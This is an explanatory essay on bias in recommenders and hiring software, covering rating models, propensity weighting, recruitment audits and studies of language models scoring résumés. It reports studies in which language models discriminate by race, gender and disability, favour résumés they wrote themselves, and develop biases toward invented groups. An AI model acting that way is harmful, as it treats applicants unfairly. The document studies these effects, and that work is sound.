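US law forbids employers to treat applicants differently because of race, so a model that uses race as an input is legally risky. The law also lets applicants challenge practices that have an adverse impact. A 2025 executive order called these adverse-impact claims into question, but its effects are still unclear. In *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants are suing a software vendor over alleged discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. In June 2026 the judge let their claims under California law proceed, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10 Workday opposed the applicants' request to sue as a class and asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people with age claims. Workday says that its customers made the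 decisions. The hearing on the age group is due on March 9, 2027, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring software, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but employers have considerable discretion in deciding whether the law covers them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* points out that the city's official example also appears to merge data from different jobs and employers, so an audit that followed it could miss the kind of disparity found at pymetrics.

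## Recommendation systems trained on ratings and clicks

A recommendation system, or recommender, predicts what each user will like and shows it to them first. Streaming services use recommenders to suggest films and songs, and recruitment sites use them to suggest candidates to recruiters. Recommenders learn largely from people's ratings and clicks, so the biases of some users can affect whose work other users see.

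### Filling in a mostly empty table

The training data form a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells are empty because nobody has time to rate everything, and the recommender has to predict the missing ratings. In one set of film ratings, 944 people gave about 100,000 ratings to 1,683 films, which fills about 6 per cent of the table.

A common method is matrix factorisation, which gives every user and every item a short list of numbers. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, use this version:

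predicted rating = overall level + user's offset + item's offset + match

The offsets account for generous users and well-liked items. To compute the match, the software multiplies each of the user's numbers by the item's corresponding number and adds up the results. Suppose the overall level is 3.5 stars, the user's offset is 0.2 and the film's is −0.1. If the user's numbers are 0.9 and −0.4 and the film's are 1.0 and 0.5, the match is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the predicted rating is 3.5 + 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.7 = 4.3 stars.

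Nobody tells the software what the numbers mean. It starts with arbitrary ones and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model fits the ratings it has:

loss = sum over rated cells of (rating − prediction)² + λ × (sum of the squares of all the numbers in the lists)

The second part keeps the numbers small so that the model does not overfit to a few ratings, and λ sets how strongly. If the user in the example gave the film five stars, the prediction was 0.7 too low. If we ignore λ, a training step of size 0.1 raises both offsets and the user's first number by 0.07 each. After many such steps, the first number might represent something like a taste for horror, because people who enjoy one horror film tend to enjoy others.

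Biased ratings can affect both the offsets and the lists. Customers of the home-services platform gave non-white workers slightly lower star ratings, and a recommender trained on those ratings would give those workers lower offsets and recommend them less to everyone. If only some readers give lower ratings to novels by women, one number in the lists may come to separate those readers from the rest, and women's novels from men's, even if the table has no column for gender.

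### Biased ratings and missing ratings

Even if every rating were fair, the table could still bias a model, because ratings are not missing at random. People mostly watch films they expect to like, and recommenders mostly show them films like these, so the table contains too many high ratings and too few low ones.

Ordinary testing can miss the resulting errors. Schnabel and colleagues built a version of the film data in which they knew every rating, then revealed 5 per cent of the ratings, mostly high ones. They compared two sets of predictions with the same number of mistakes. The first set wrongly gave five stars to some films that users would rate one star, and the second did so for films that users would rate four stars. Across all the ratings, the first set was worse, with an average error of 0.102 stars compared with 0.026. On the revealed ratings alone, it appeared better, with an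 error of 0.011 compared with 0.173, because those ratings included very few one-star ratings.

The researchers corrected this with inverse-propensity weights, which work like the weights for selective labels. The propensity of a rating is the chance that it appears in the table. The correction divides each error by the propensity:

corrected average error = (1 / number of cells in the table) × sum over rated cells of (error / propensity)

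A rating with a propensity of 0.1 therefore counts ten times. To train a model, the developer likewise divides each squared error in the loss by the rating's propensity.

This removes the distortion from missing ratings but leaves any bias in the ratings themselves. Suppose 100 people read each of two equally good novels, one by a man and one by a woman. Half of each book's readers think it deserves five stars and half think it deserves one, so a fair average is 3.0. Among the man's readers, 40 per cent of those who liked the book rate it, and 10 per cent of those who disliked it do. Among the woman's readers, 20 per cent of each group rate the book, and everyone who rates it takes off half a star because the author is a woman.

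| | Novel by a man | Novel by a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings in the table | 20 of 5 stars, 5 of 1 star | 10 of 4.5 stars, 10 of 0.5 stars |
| Simple average | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Average with inverse-propensity weights | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Fair average | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The man's five-star ratings each count 2.5 times and his one-star ratings each count ten times, so they represent 50 readers of each kind. The woman's ratings all count five times, so her average does not change. The correction reduces the gap from 1.7 stars to 0.5, and the remaining half star is the readers' bias. Weighting estimates how people would rate the book if they all rated it, including any bias in their ratings.

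The correction could even widen a gap. If prejudiced readers usually avoid books by women, they will rarely rate them, so the correction will give large weights to the few harsh ratings they do submit.

The method works well for its intended purpose. Schnabel and colleagues trained models on more than 300,000 ratings of songs that Yahoo users had chosen for themselves, and tested them on ratings of randomly chosen songs. The weights cut the average squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. In a smaller test with 290 people shopping for coats, the error fell from 1.20 to 1.09.

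The researchers had to estimate the propensities. For the songs, they used a small sample of random ratings and this rule:

propensity of a rating of r = (share of r among the available ratings × share of cells filled) / share of r in the random sample

If five-star ratings make up 20 per cent of the available ratings but 5 per cent of the random sample, and 2 per cent of the table is filled in, the propensity of a five-star rating is 8 per cent. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, warns that the method is guaranteed to remove the distortion only when the propensities are correct, and that checking them in complex settings is an open problem. In Schnabel's simulations, though, even poor estimates of the propensities gave better predictions than no correction. As with selective labels, the weights also fail if some kinds of rating never appear.

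### Choosing films in a hurry

Many recommenders learn from clicks, which people often make with little thought. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Automating Automaticity* that models trained on quick choices will be more biased than models trained on careful ones. The idea resembles the hypothesis that haste lets implicit bias affect résumé screening, but this team assigned time pressure at random, which the researchers in the résumé pilot did not do.

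Participants chose four films from a list of up to 42 and received a link to watch one of them. Each film came with a real review and a randomly assigned name, as in "Amanda A. recommends", that suggested the recommender's race and gender. The researchers counted a recommender as part of the participant's own group if the two shared a race or gender. To create time pressure, they gave some participants five minutes, a warning that this was not much time, and a clock that counted in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes, an assurance that this was plenty, and a slower clock. In the first experiment, the rushed group took 3.8 minutes on average and the other group 5.7, both well within their limits.

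The first experiment had 981 participants, who roughly matched the racial make-up of the United States. The second had 753, all white men, which made their own group simpler to define. For each experiment, the researchers used choices from 70 per cent of the participants to train two models, one on rushed choices and the other on unrushed ones. Both models then ranked films for the remaining participants. The inputs included the film's rating, whether it belonged to the user's favourite genre, and the race and gender of both the user and the recommender.

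| | Rushed | Not rushed |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: extra chance of choosing an own-group film | 3.1 points | 1.4 points |
| First experiment: own-group films' advantage in the model's ranking | 2.7 places | About 1 place |
| Second experiment: extra chance of choosing an own-group film | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Second experiment: own-group films' advantage in the model's ranking | 3.3 places | 1.9 places |

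The first experiment fits the theory, but the evidence is not very strong. In the researchers' regression table, the unrushed gap is 0.9 points instead of 1.4, which is small enough to be due to chance. The effect of rushing is 2.1 points, with a standard error of 1.0.

In the second experiment, neither gap in people's choices was statistically significant, and rushing did not increase the bias. But both models favoured own-group films, and the one trained on rushed choices favoured them more.

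### How pooling turns a small gap into a ranking

A model can rank films more unequally than people choose them because it pools many people's choices. Suppose it has to rank 40 films, half of them recommended by members of the user's own group. In the unrushed half of the second experiment, participants chose about 13.2 per cent of the own-group films they saw and 12.4 per cent of the others. If the films were otherwise identical, the model would predict these rates for the two groups of films and rank all 20 own-group films first. The own-group films would then rank 20 places higher on average, although the difference in how often people chose them was 0.8 percentage points.

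In practice, films also differ in genre and quality. If the model's predictions within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same gap gives own-group films an average advantage of about 1.8 places. If the researchers instead ranked the films by how often a handful of people had chosen each one, chance would make these rates vary much more, perhaps with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the advantage would shrink to less than half a place. Pooling averages out this chance variation but keeps the group gap, so the gap affects the order more.

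Pooling also spreads bias from some users to others. If a tenth of users avoid films recommended by another group, and the model cannot distinguish these users from the rest, it will rank those films lower for everyone.

Agan and colleagues add that pooling makes bias easier to detect, because a model's rankings contain less noise than people's choices. This is true of bias in the model but not of bias in the people. If the small gap in the participants' choices arose by chance, the model turned it into a consistent preference. The margins of error apply only to how these particular models rank films, and do not account for how the models might have differed if the researchers had trained them on other participants. The second experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can be biased when its training data show no clear bias, but weak evidence that haste caused the bias.

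A third experiment tested whether a biased ranking affects what people choose. All 757 participants were white men in the rushed condition. Half saw the films in random order, and the gap in their choices was less than one point and not significant. The other half saw them in an order set by the model trained on rushed choices from the second experiment. This model ranked own-group films 8.3 places higher, about the same advantage it gave the user's favourite genre. In this half, the gap was about 4 points. Films near the top get more attention, so participants would probably have chosen more own-group films even if they ignored the names. But the researchers also told this half that the films were ordered by how much they would like them, which may have encouraged them to trust the order.

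*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025), a trial registration with the same main title, describes plans for two larger experiments, each with 1,600 white men. The rushed participants would have five minutes in one experiment and one minute in the other, because the researchers did not know how much time pressure makes people choose automatically. Each experiment would be large enough to detect an effect of about 2.1 points, the size of the effect of rushing in the earlier experiment. The registration, last updated in July 2025, gives no results.

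### News Feed and People You May Know

Agan and colleagues also examined two of Facebook's recommenders in 2020. News Feed ranks posts, including those by a user's friends, and People You May Know suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 people, respondents said they thought more carefully about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. The researchers therefore expected News Feed to be more biased.

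In the United States, 662 people shared their screens with an interviewer on a video call. They went through the first 60 posts in their News Feed and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they wanted to see each post by a person. The interviewer recorded the apparent race of the person who posted it. For People You May Know, 436 of the participants went through the first 60 suggestions and rated how familiar each person was. In India, where about 200 people took part, the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims instead of racial groups.

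| | News Feed: own-group advantage | People You May Know: own-group advantage |
|---|---|---|
| United States (race) | 1.19 places | None detected |
| India (religion) | 1.11 places | None detected |

These figures compare posts that users equally wanted to see, or suggested friends who were equally familiar to them. American users gave similar ratings to posts by people of their own race and of other races, so News Feed's ranking did not match what they said they wanted. The users may have hidden a racial preference, but the researchers had not told them that the study was about race, and none of the 50 people the researchers asked had guessed that it was.

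The two recommenders differ in much more than how carefully people use them. News Feed ranks posts by people the user already knows, while People You May Know mostly suggests people the user hasn't befriended. If users are closer to friends of their own race and react to them more often, News Feed could learn to favour those friends without any automatic bias. The gap remained when the researchers looked only at posts by non-relatives, but closeness between friends could still contribute to it. The two comparisons also hold different things constant, since knowing someone is different from wanting them as a friend. The audit covered only the first 60 suggestions, so it would miss any bias in who was included in them.

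Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not isolate the effect of automatic behaviour and that they cannot know how Facebook's algorithms work. The audits are fairly strong evidence that News Feed favoured users' own groups in 2020, but much weaker evidence about why it did so.

The researchers suggest two ways to reduce this kind of bias. A platform could ask a small sample of users what they want to see, predict where clicks differ from those answers, and adjust its rankings to compensate. It could also compare a quick behaviour, such as pausing over a post, with a slower one, such as writing a comment, and treat the difference as a sign of automatic bias. Unlike inverse-propensity weights, these methods try to correct the clicks themselves. Neither would remove a prejudice that people hold deliberately and express in their answers and comments.

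### Musicians, job adverts and candidates

Recommenders do not always widen a gap in their data. *Fair Community Detection and Structure Learning in Heterogeneous Graphical Models* (2021) tested music recommenders on the listening histories of a sample of Last.fm users whose gender could be identified. It concluded that standard collaborative filtering, the family of methods that includes matrix factorisation, may increase or decrease gender bias towards artists. Listeners may not notice either effect. *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* (2025) found that Italian listeners had limited awareness that recommendations under-represent women.

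The user's own gender can also affect recommendations. Music recommenders tend to favour artists who are already popular, and *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that all but one of the personalised methods tested made this tendency stronger for female listeners. *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure* (2026) tracked automated accounts and found gender bias in the political content YouTube recommended to them. A simple collaborative-filtering model reproduced the bias.

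Such differences can affect which vacancies job seekers hear about. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) describes how Zhang and Kuhn found gender bias in the recommenders of Chinese job boards, and how Lambrecht and Tucker found that Facebook showed neutrally worded adverts for science and technology careers disproportionately to men. Many newer systems convert résumés and job adverts into embeddings and recommend the closest matches. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) warns that any link these embeddings make between gender and occupation can affect the ranking before an employer applies its own rules.

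The most detailed evidence about candidates comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people about vacancies. Since 2023, a recommender has first shown them a list of 100 candidates, which they can use or ignore. Jobindex trained the recommender on whether candidates had replied positively to recruiters. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies from a 27-month period.

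They divided the selection rate for women's CVs by the rate for men's, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. To compare the recommender with the recruiters, they took the same number of its top candidates for each vacancy as the recruiters had contacted.

| Who made the selection | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|
| Recommender alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who ignored the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.85 |

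If the American four-fifths rule applied in Denmark, the recommender would fail it and both groups of recruiters would pass. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recommender may have learned from the period before September 2021, when recruiters could see names and photographs. However, the ratios compare the people selected with everyone in the database, whether or not they were qualified. If Jobindex handles many vacancies in construction, for example, even a fair recommender would select more men. The mix of vacancies cannot easily explain the whole gap in recruiters' choices, because they contacted women at a lower rate than men in 85 per cent of job categories. Among candidates in childcare, where most CVs come from women, the ratio was 0.73.

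Recruiters chose when to use the list, often according to the type of job, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may reflect different vacancies. Comparing candidates for the same vacancies avoids this problem. Where recruiters used the list, the recommender's top candidates had a ratio of 0.71, compared with 0.85 for the people the recruiters contacted. The recruiters narrowed the gap both through their choices from the list, which had a ratio of 0.79, and by adding candidates from their own searches, who had a ratio of 0.88.

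Women also fared somewhat better near the top of the recommender's list than further down, with a ratio of 0.64 for all 100 candidates and 0.70 for the top ones. An employer that contacted only the highest-ranked people would therefore see a smaller gap than one that contacted everyone on the list. Contacting more women did not seem to make recruiters less successful. Vacancies with higher ratios had slightly more positive replies, although the correlation was only 0.07.

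## Language models that read and rank résumés

Amazon, pymetrics and Jobindex had to collect records before training a model. An employer can now skip this step by giving a language model a job advert and résumés and asking it to score them. A language model is software trained to predict text, and the same one may also draft emails and explain tax rules. Its training data usually doesn't include the employer's past decisions, in which case it cannot have learned the habits of that employer's recruiters. Any human bias it has comes mainly from its training text and from the people its developer paid to judge its answers.

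### Associations in ordinary text

Pretraining, the first stage of training, doesn't require anyone to label data. The model predicts each next word in a huge collection of web pages, books and other documents, and adjusts its weights to make the correct word more likely. If writers follow "the engineer said that" with "he" more often than "she", the model will give "he" a higher probability, whether the engineers were real or imagined.

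Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan measured such associations in 2017 using word embeddings. Software computes an embedding for each word from the words that appear near it, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists of numbers. The researchers adapted the implicit association test, replacing reaction times with the similarity between lists:

association of a name = average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words

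effect size = (average association of white names − average association of Black names) / SD across all the names

For names from the Boston and Chicago résumé experiment, the effect size was 1.50 standard deviations. This cannot be compared with results from human test-takers, because the standard deviation here measures variation among names rather than among people. But the result shows that ordinary text, even without hiring records, links the names that got fewer callbacks with less pleasant words.

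The same embeddings also contained accurate information about the labour market. The more closely they associated an occupation with women, the larger the share of its workers who were women, with a correlation of 0.90. A model can correctly learn that most engineers are men, but it is biased if it then gives a particular woman a lower score for an engineering job because of that.

### How a taste becomes a reward

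A pretrained model can continue a text but is poor at following instructions, so developers train it further. This later stage is called post-training, or alignment when its purpose is to make the model behave as people want. Typically, people write examples of good answers, and raters look at pairs of answers and choose the better one. From these choices the developer trains a reward model, which gives every answer a number, r. The usual method relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised for ranking things from paired comparisons:

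P(rater prefers answer A to answer B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Raters are expected to choose each of two answers half the time if the rewards are equal, and to choose the answer with the higher reward 73 per cent of the time if the difference is 1.

Suppose raters compare pairs of equally helpful answers, one in standard American English and one in African American English. Four-fifths of the raters have no preference and choose at random, but the other fifth always choose standard English. Standard English then wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, and its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If an equal number of raters had always chosen African American English, the two preferences would have cancelled out. The formula has no term for raters' preferences, so this one raises the reward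 just as a difference in quality would.

The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal solution is:

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B) / β)

If the odds start even and β is 0.1, the new odds are about 58 to 1. The model would use standard English 98 per cent of the time, even though most raters had no preference. Real training stops short of the ideal solution, so the effect would usually be smaller.

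Joel Mire and colleagues reported in 2025 that reward models often gave lower rewards to texts in African American English than to matching texts in standard English. The models were also about 4 per cent less accurate at predicting people's preferences when the text was in African American English. Raters' attitudes are one possible source of these differences. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2022 that raters with more racist beliefs were more likely to label African American English toxic and less likely to label anti-Black language toxic.

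Post-training can also hide a bias without removing it. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, even when the text never mentioned race. Training on human preferences had improved the models' explicit statements about Black people but left this dialect bias in place. The bias may matter less for résumés, which people mostly write in standard English, than for interview transcripts.

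Raters can also have the opposite effect, for example if they reward answers that take care not to disadvantage women or minorities. Post-training could therefore preserve, reduce or reverse a bias learned from text, and the only way to find out which is to test the finished model.

### What the audits found

Most tests of these models are correspondence experiments with a model in place of the employer. They have not produced one consistent answer.

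In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three models that compute embeddings for whole documents instead of single words. The researchers put different names on 554 résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the 10 per cent of résumés that were most similar. The models significantly favoured white names in 85 per cent of tests and Black names in 9 per cent. They favoured men's names in 52 per cent and women's in 11 per cent. When white men's names were compared with Black men's, the models favoured the white men's names in every test.

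These percentages are shares of tests, so they measure how consistent the preference was, not how large. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, write that Black men's résumés were "selected 0% of the time" compared with white men's. This should mean that the models favored Black men's names in none of the tests. They could still have selected many Black men's résumés.

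An, Huang, Lin and Tai asked five chat models to score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100, with names and qualifications assigned at random. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), their account of the study, reports that all five models gave women higher scores and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, Black women scored 0.38 points above white men, white women 0.22 above and Black men 0.30 below. With equal numbers of men and women, the average gap between Black and white applicants would be 0.07 points, because the advantage for Black women nearly cancels the penalty for Black men. An auditor who compared applicants only by race could easily miss both effects. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35 per cent of applicants, Black men's chances of advancing would fall by 1.4 percentage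 points and Black women's would rise by 1.7.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the large American callback experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters to 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model was given one invented candidate for an entry-level job at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. The researchers compared 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, answered yes 2.1 percentage points more often for white names than for Black names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender bias favoured women.

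The 2.1-point gap matches the one Kline and colleagues found among employers, but GPT-3.5 Turbo selected 91 per cent of candidates, so white names got only about 2 per cent more callbacks, compared with 9 per cent more from the employers. Claude 3 Haiku, a small 2024 model, had the largest gap in the audit, 5.8 points in favour of women. It selected only a quarter of candidates, which works out at roughly 28 per cent of women and 22 per cent of men. The men's rate is 79 per cent of the women's, just low enough to fail the four-fifths test.

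Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, had 29 models choose between pairs of candidates in 177 occupations. The résumés stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status. After controlling for qualifications, they found that post-trained models favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled candidates. Correspondence experiments have found that human employers penalise disability much more, giving disabled applicants 41 per cent fewer positive replies.

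*Automating inequality?*, published in PNAS in November 2026, had six language models both write and score résumés. The models included GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek 3.2 (Antipov, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, 2026). They produced 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, from instructions that varied the applicant's gender. Women scored about 2.7 per cent lower than men in occupations where fewer than 10 per cent of workers are women, and higher by about the same amount where more than 80 per cent are. The average gap across all occupations was close to zero.

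| Audit | Models released | Task | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | By April 2024 | Match résumés to an advert | Mostly favoured men | Mostly favoured white names |
| An and colleagues, in VoxDev | 2023–24 | Score from 0 to 100 | Favoured women | Most marked down Black men |
| Wang and colleagues | 2024–25 | Choose between two candidates | Favoured women | Favoured Black candidates |
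| Gao and colleagues, oldest model | 2023 | Answer yes or no | Favoured men | Favoured white names |
| Gao and colleagues, other models | 2024–26 | Answer yes or no | Favoured women or no gap | Favoured Black names or no gap |
| The PNAS study | 2024–26 | Write and then score | Depended on the occupation | Gender only |

### Same model, opposite results

The dates of the models explain only part of this disagreement. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured women when An and colleagues asked it for scores, but men when Gao and colleagues asked it for a yes or no. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, but version differences cannot explain every such conflict. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé audits of the same version of ChatGPT 3.5. One found extensive gender and racial bias. The other found neither, but did find discrimination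 based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

Different tasks can give different measurements of a model's bias partly because they test it at different levels of candidate quality. If a model accepts 91 per cent of candidates, its decisions can show a preference only among the weakest, whereas a cutoff of 80 points separates good candidates from very good ones. Heckman and Siegelman raised a similar objection to callback experiments.

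Asking a model to compare candidates can also reveal a preference that separate scores barely show. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) asked 22 models to choose between two résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. All 22 models favoured the women's names. When the models rated each résumé separately, the women's advantage was negligible.

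When comparing two candidates, many models also tend to favour one position, either the first or the second. *Fragile preferences* reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, chose the woman in 54.8 per cent of comparisons between a man and a woman, but chose the candidate in its favoured position in 92.8 per cent. An audit that always listed the man first would mostly measure the effect of position. An employer's own results might also mostly reflect position if its software lists candidates in the order they applied.

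The choice of names affects the result even when every name clearly signals race. Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When they instead used white names that were only as common as the Black ones, the result reversed, and the models favoured Black names in 52 per cent of tests and white names in 22 per cent. Part of what looked like racial bias was therefore a preference for common names. That preference still disadvantages applicants with unusual names, and distinctively Black names will usually be less common in the training text because Black Americans are a minority. It also means that two careful audits of the same model could reach opposite conclusions about race just by using different names.

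Most audits compare groups only with each other, so they can miss the effect of including any name at all. *Fairness Is Not Enough* also scored résumés without names. One Google model gave an underqualified candidate a lower score when the résumé had a Black, Hispanic or white name than when it had none. If all three penalties were equal, comparing the racial groups would show no bias, although an applicant who left out their name would have an advantage.

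### Gaps that cancel out

In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, says the PNAS study suggests that some earlier audits found little gender bias because they averaged over occupations, some where the bias favored men and others where it favored women. He adds that a model can look fair on average without being fair in any one occupation. The pooled figures for pymetrics hid racial gaps in much the same way.

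Other studies offer some support for this. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, the journal version of Rozado's study, cites an audit of ChatGPT in which gender bias appeared in jobs that were unusual for the candidate's gender. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026), who tested automated CV screening with synthetic data, also conclude that fairness needs checking in each context. But cancellation cannot explain all the results. An and colleagues found that models favoured women in both male-dominated and female-dominated occupations, and Wang and colleagues found that the advantage for women was larger in better-paid occupations.

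The PNAS study also differs from these audits in using résumés written by the models. The models' résumés for women more often emphasised friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier could still tell whether a résumé was written for a woman or a man 81 per cent of the time. The wording and the stated gender each affected the scores, the latter even when the wording stayed the same. A woman could therefore lose points both for how a model worded her résumé and for her stated gender when a model scored it.

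Giving the models detailed information about education and experience reduced the differences in wording, but the bias in scoring remained. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the results also varied by model and by how the researchers signalled gender.

In a simulated first screening round, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass. The study did not follow real applicants, who would edit what a model wrote and might not tell it their gender.

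### What post-training changes

If pretraining text favours white men and later models favour women and Black candidates, post-training is an obvious explanation. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing ten pairs of models, each a pretrained model and its post-trained version. They report that post-training increased the advantage for women by 396 per cent, the advantage for Black candidates by 413 per cent, and the penalty for disability by 152 per cent.

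The percentages are large because the pretrained models' preferences were tiny. Converted into choices between two otherwise identical candidates, the estimates are roughly as follows:

| Candidate | Chosen by the pretrained model | Chosen after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, against a man | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Black, against white | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| Disabled, against not disabled | 49.1% | 47.8% |

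The pretrained models also hardly responded to qualifications, so they were choosing almost at random. Post-training raised the weight on each qualification by 235 to 352 per cent. Much of the increase in bias may reflect models learning to make a choice at all. The weights on gender and race grew only somewhat more than the weights on qualifications, and the weight on disability grew less. These comparisons are good evidence that post-training produces the preferences seen in finished models, but weaker evidence that pretrained models are fair, because a model that cannot do the task has little chance to show a bias.

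The advantage for women and Black candidates depended on what their résumés listed. Post-training increased the credit that models gave them for skills and experience, but it also added a penalty for women, Black and disabled candidates whose résumés listed no work experience. This resembles statistical discrimination, since the models had less information about these applicants.

To find out why disabled candidates did worse, the researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developer publishes its data. Among about 110,000 safety examples, 34 per cent fewer argued for equal standing regardless of disability than regardless of gender, and 40 per cent fewer than regardless of race. Models may therefore have learned the norm of equal treatment less well for disability. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not retrain the model with more such examples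 to see whether the penalty disappeared.

Gao and colleagues interpret their results as a progression from bias in favour of white applicants, through overcorrection, towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this progression, since GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. But the newest model in the audit, GLM-5.1, favoured Black names by 1.6 points, more than most older models did. The evidence for the initial bias towards white applicants also comes from only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* reports that other researchers also suspect overcorrection and caution against calling the result a "fairness fix".

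A model could help a woman get an interview and then advise her to ask for less money, because what post-training teaches models about hiring women does not seem to extend to salary advice. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), a model recommended salaries $2,408 higher on average when told the candidate was a man. In a second experiment with 80,000 queries, all four models tested recommended higher salaries for men's names than for women's. The models in the PNAS study suggested 1.6 per cent less for women, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. When the researchers used names instead of stating gender, five of the six models still suggested less for women in occupations with a large pay gap, while GPT 5.4 suggested more.

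Employers cannot easily correct these biases by giving the models instructions. In the PNAS study, telling the models to be neutral about gender barely changed the results, while telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 per cent, many times the original gap. Carrasco Farré says many companies rely on such instructions.

None of these résumé audits includes a model released after April 2026. Because the direction of bias has changed from one model to the next, the results are a poor guide to how newer models treat applicants. An employer would have to test the model it uses, with the instructions it gives that model, for each kind of job.

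### Biases without a human source

Language models can develop biases without learning them from human opinions about a group. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models assign tasks to members of groups that were invented for the experiment and did not differ in ability. The models still came to treat the groups differently, and divided the tasks between them more unequally than human participants did. The effect was stronger in newer and larger models.

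The researchers attribute the effect to too little exploration, which also produces such biases in people. For example, an agent might try one worker from each of two invented groups and then always pick from the group with the higher success rate so far. If workers in both groups succeed 70 per cent of the time, there is a 42 per cent chance that one of the first two succeeds and the other fails. The agent will then never again try the group whose worker failed, because that group's success rate stays at zero while the other's can never fall that far. It therefore gets no further evidence that could correct its choice.

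Most of the remedies that Wu and colleagues tried had little effect, but rewarding the models for exploration reliably reduced the inequality. The hiring model that gave a bonus to applicants with unusual features used the same principle. The models' tendency to settle too soon may come from training on human text or from raters who like decisive answers, but training could not have taught them which invented group to favour. The finding matters more for a model that sees the results of its earlier choices than for one that reads each résumé independently.

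In 2025 Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang found that language models also tended to favour résumés they had written themselves over versions written by people, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring across 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. Measures that targeted the models' ability to recognise their own text cut the bias by more than half.

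This bias favours users of a particular product, whatever their race or sex. It would create a gap between groups if, for instance, younger applicants used the employer's model more often than older ones. Removing names would not help, because the bias depends on how the résumé is written. The bias would also be hard to detect with an ordinary name-swapping audit, which gives every group the same résumé.

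## How models enlarge a bias and feed it back to people

Auditors mostly find small gaps in language models' scores. The harm these gaps do depends on how selective the employer is, how closely recruiters follow the scores, and whether the resulting decisions become training data for the next model.

### A small gap and a high cutoff

Suppose two groups of equal size apply for a job. A model's scores are normally distributed in each group with a standard deviation of 1, but group A averages 0.15 and group B averages −0.15. With this gap of 0.3 standard deviations, a random member of group A outscores a random member of group B only 58 per cent of the time.

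To select the top tenth of all applicants, the employer needs a cutoff of about 1.30. That is 1.15 standard deviations above group A's average and 1.45 above group B's, so 12.6 per cent of group A and 7.4 per cent of group B pass.

| Selected overall | Group A | Group B | A's rate divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 56.0% | 44.0% | 1.3 |
| Top tenth | 12.6% | 7.4% | 1.7 |
| Top hundredth | 1.38% | 0.62% | 2.2 |

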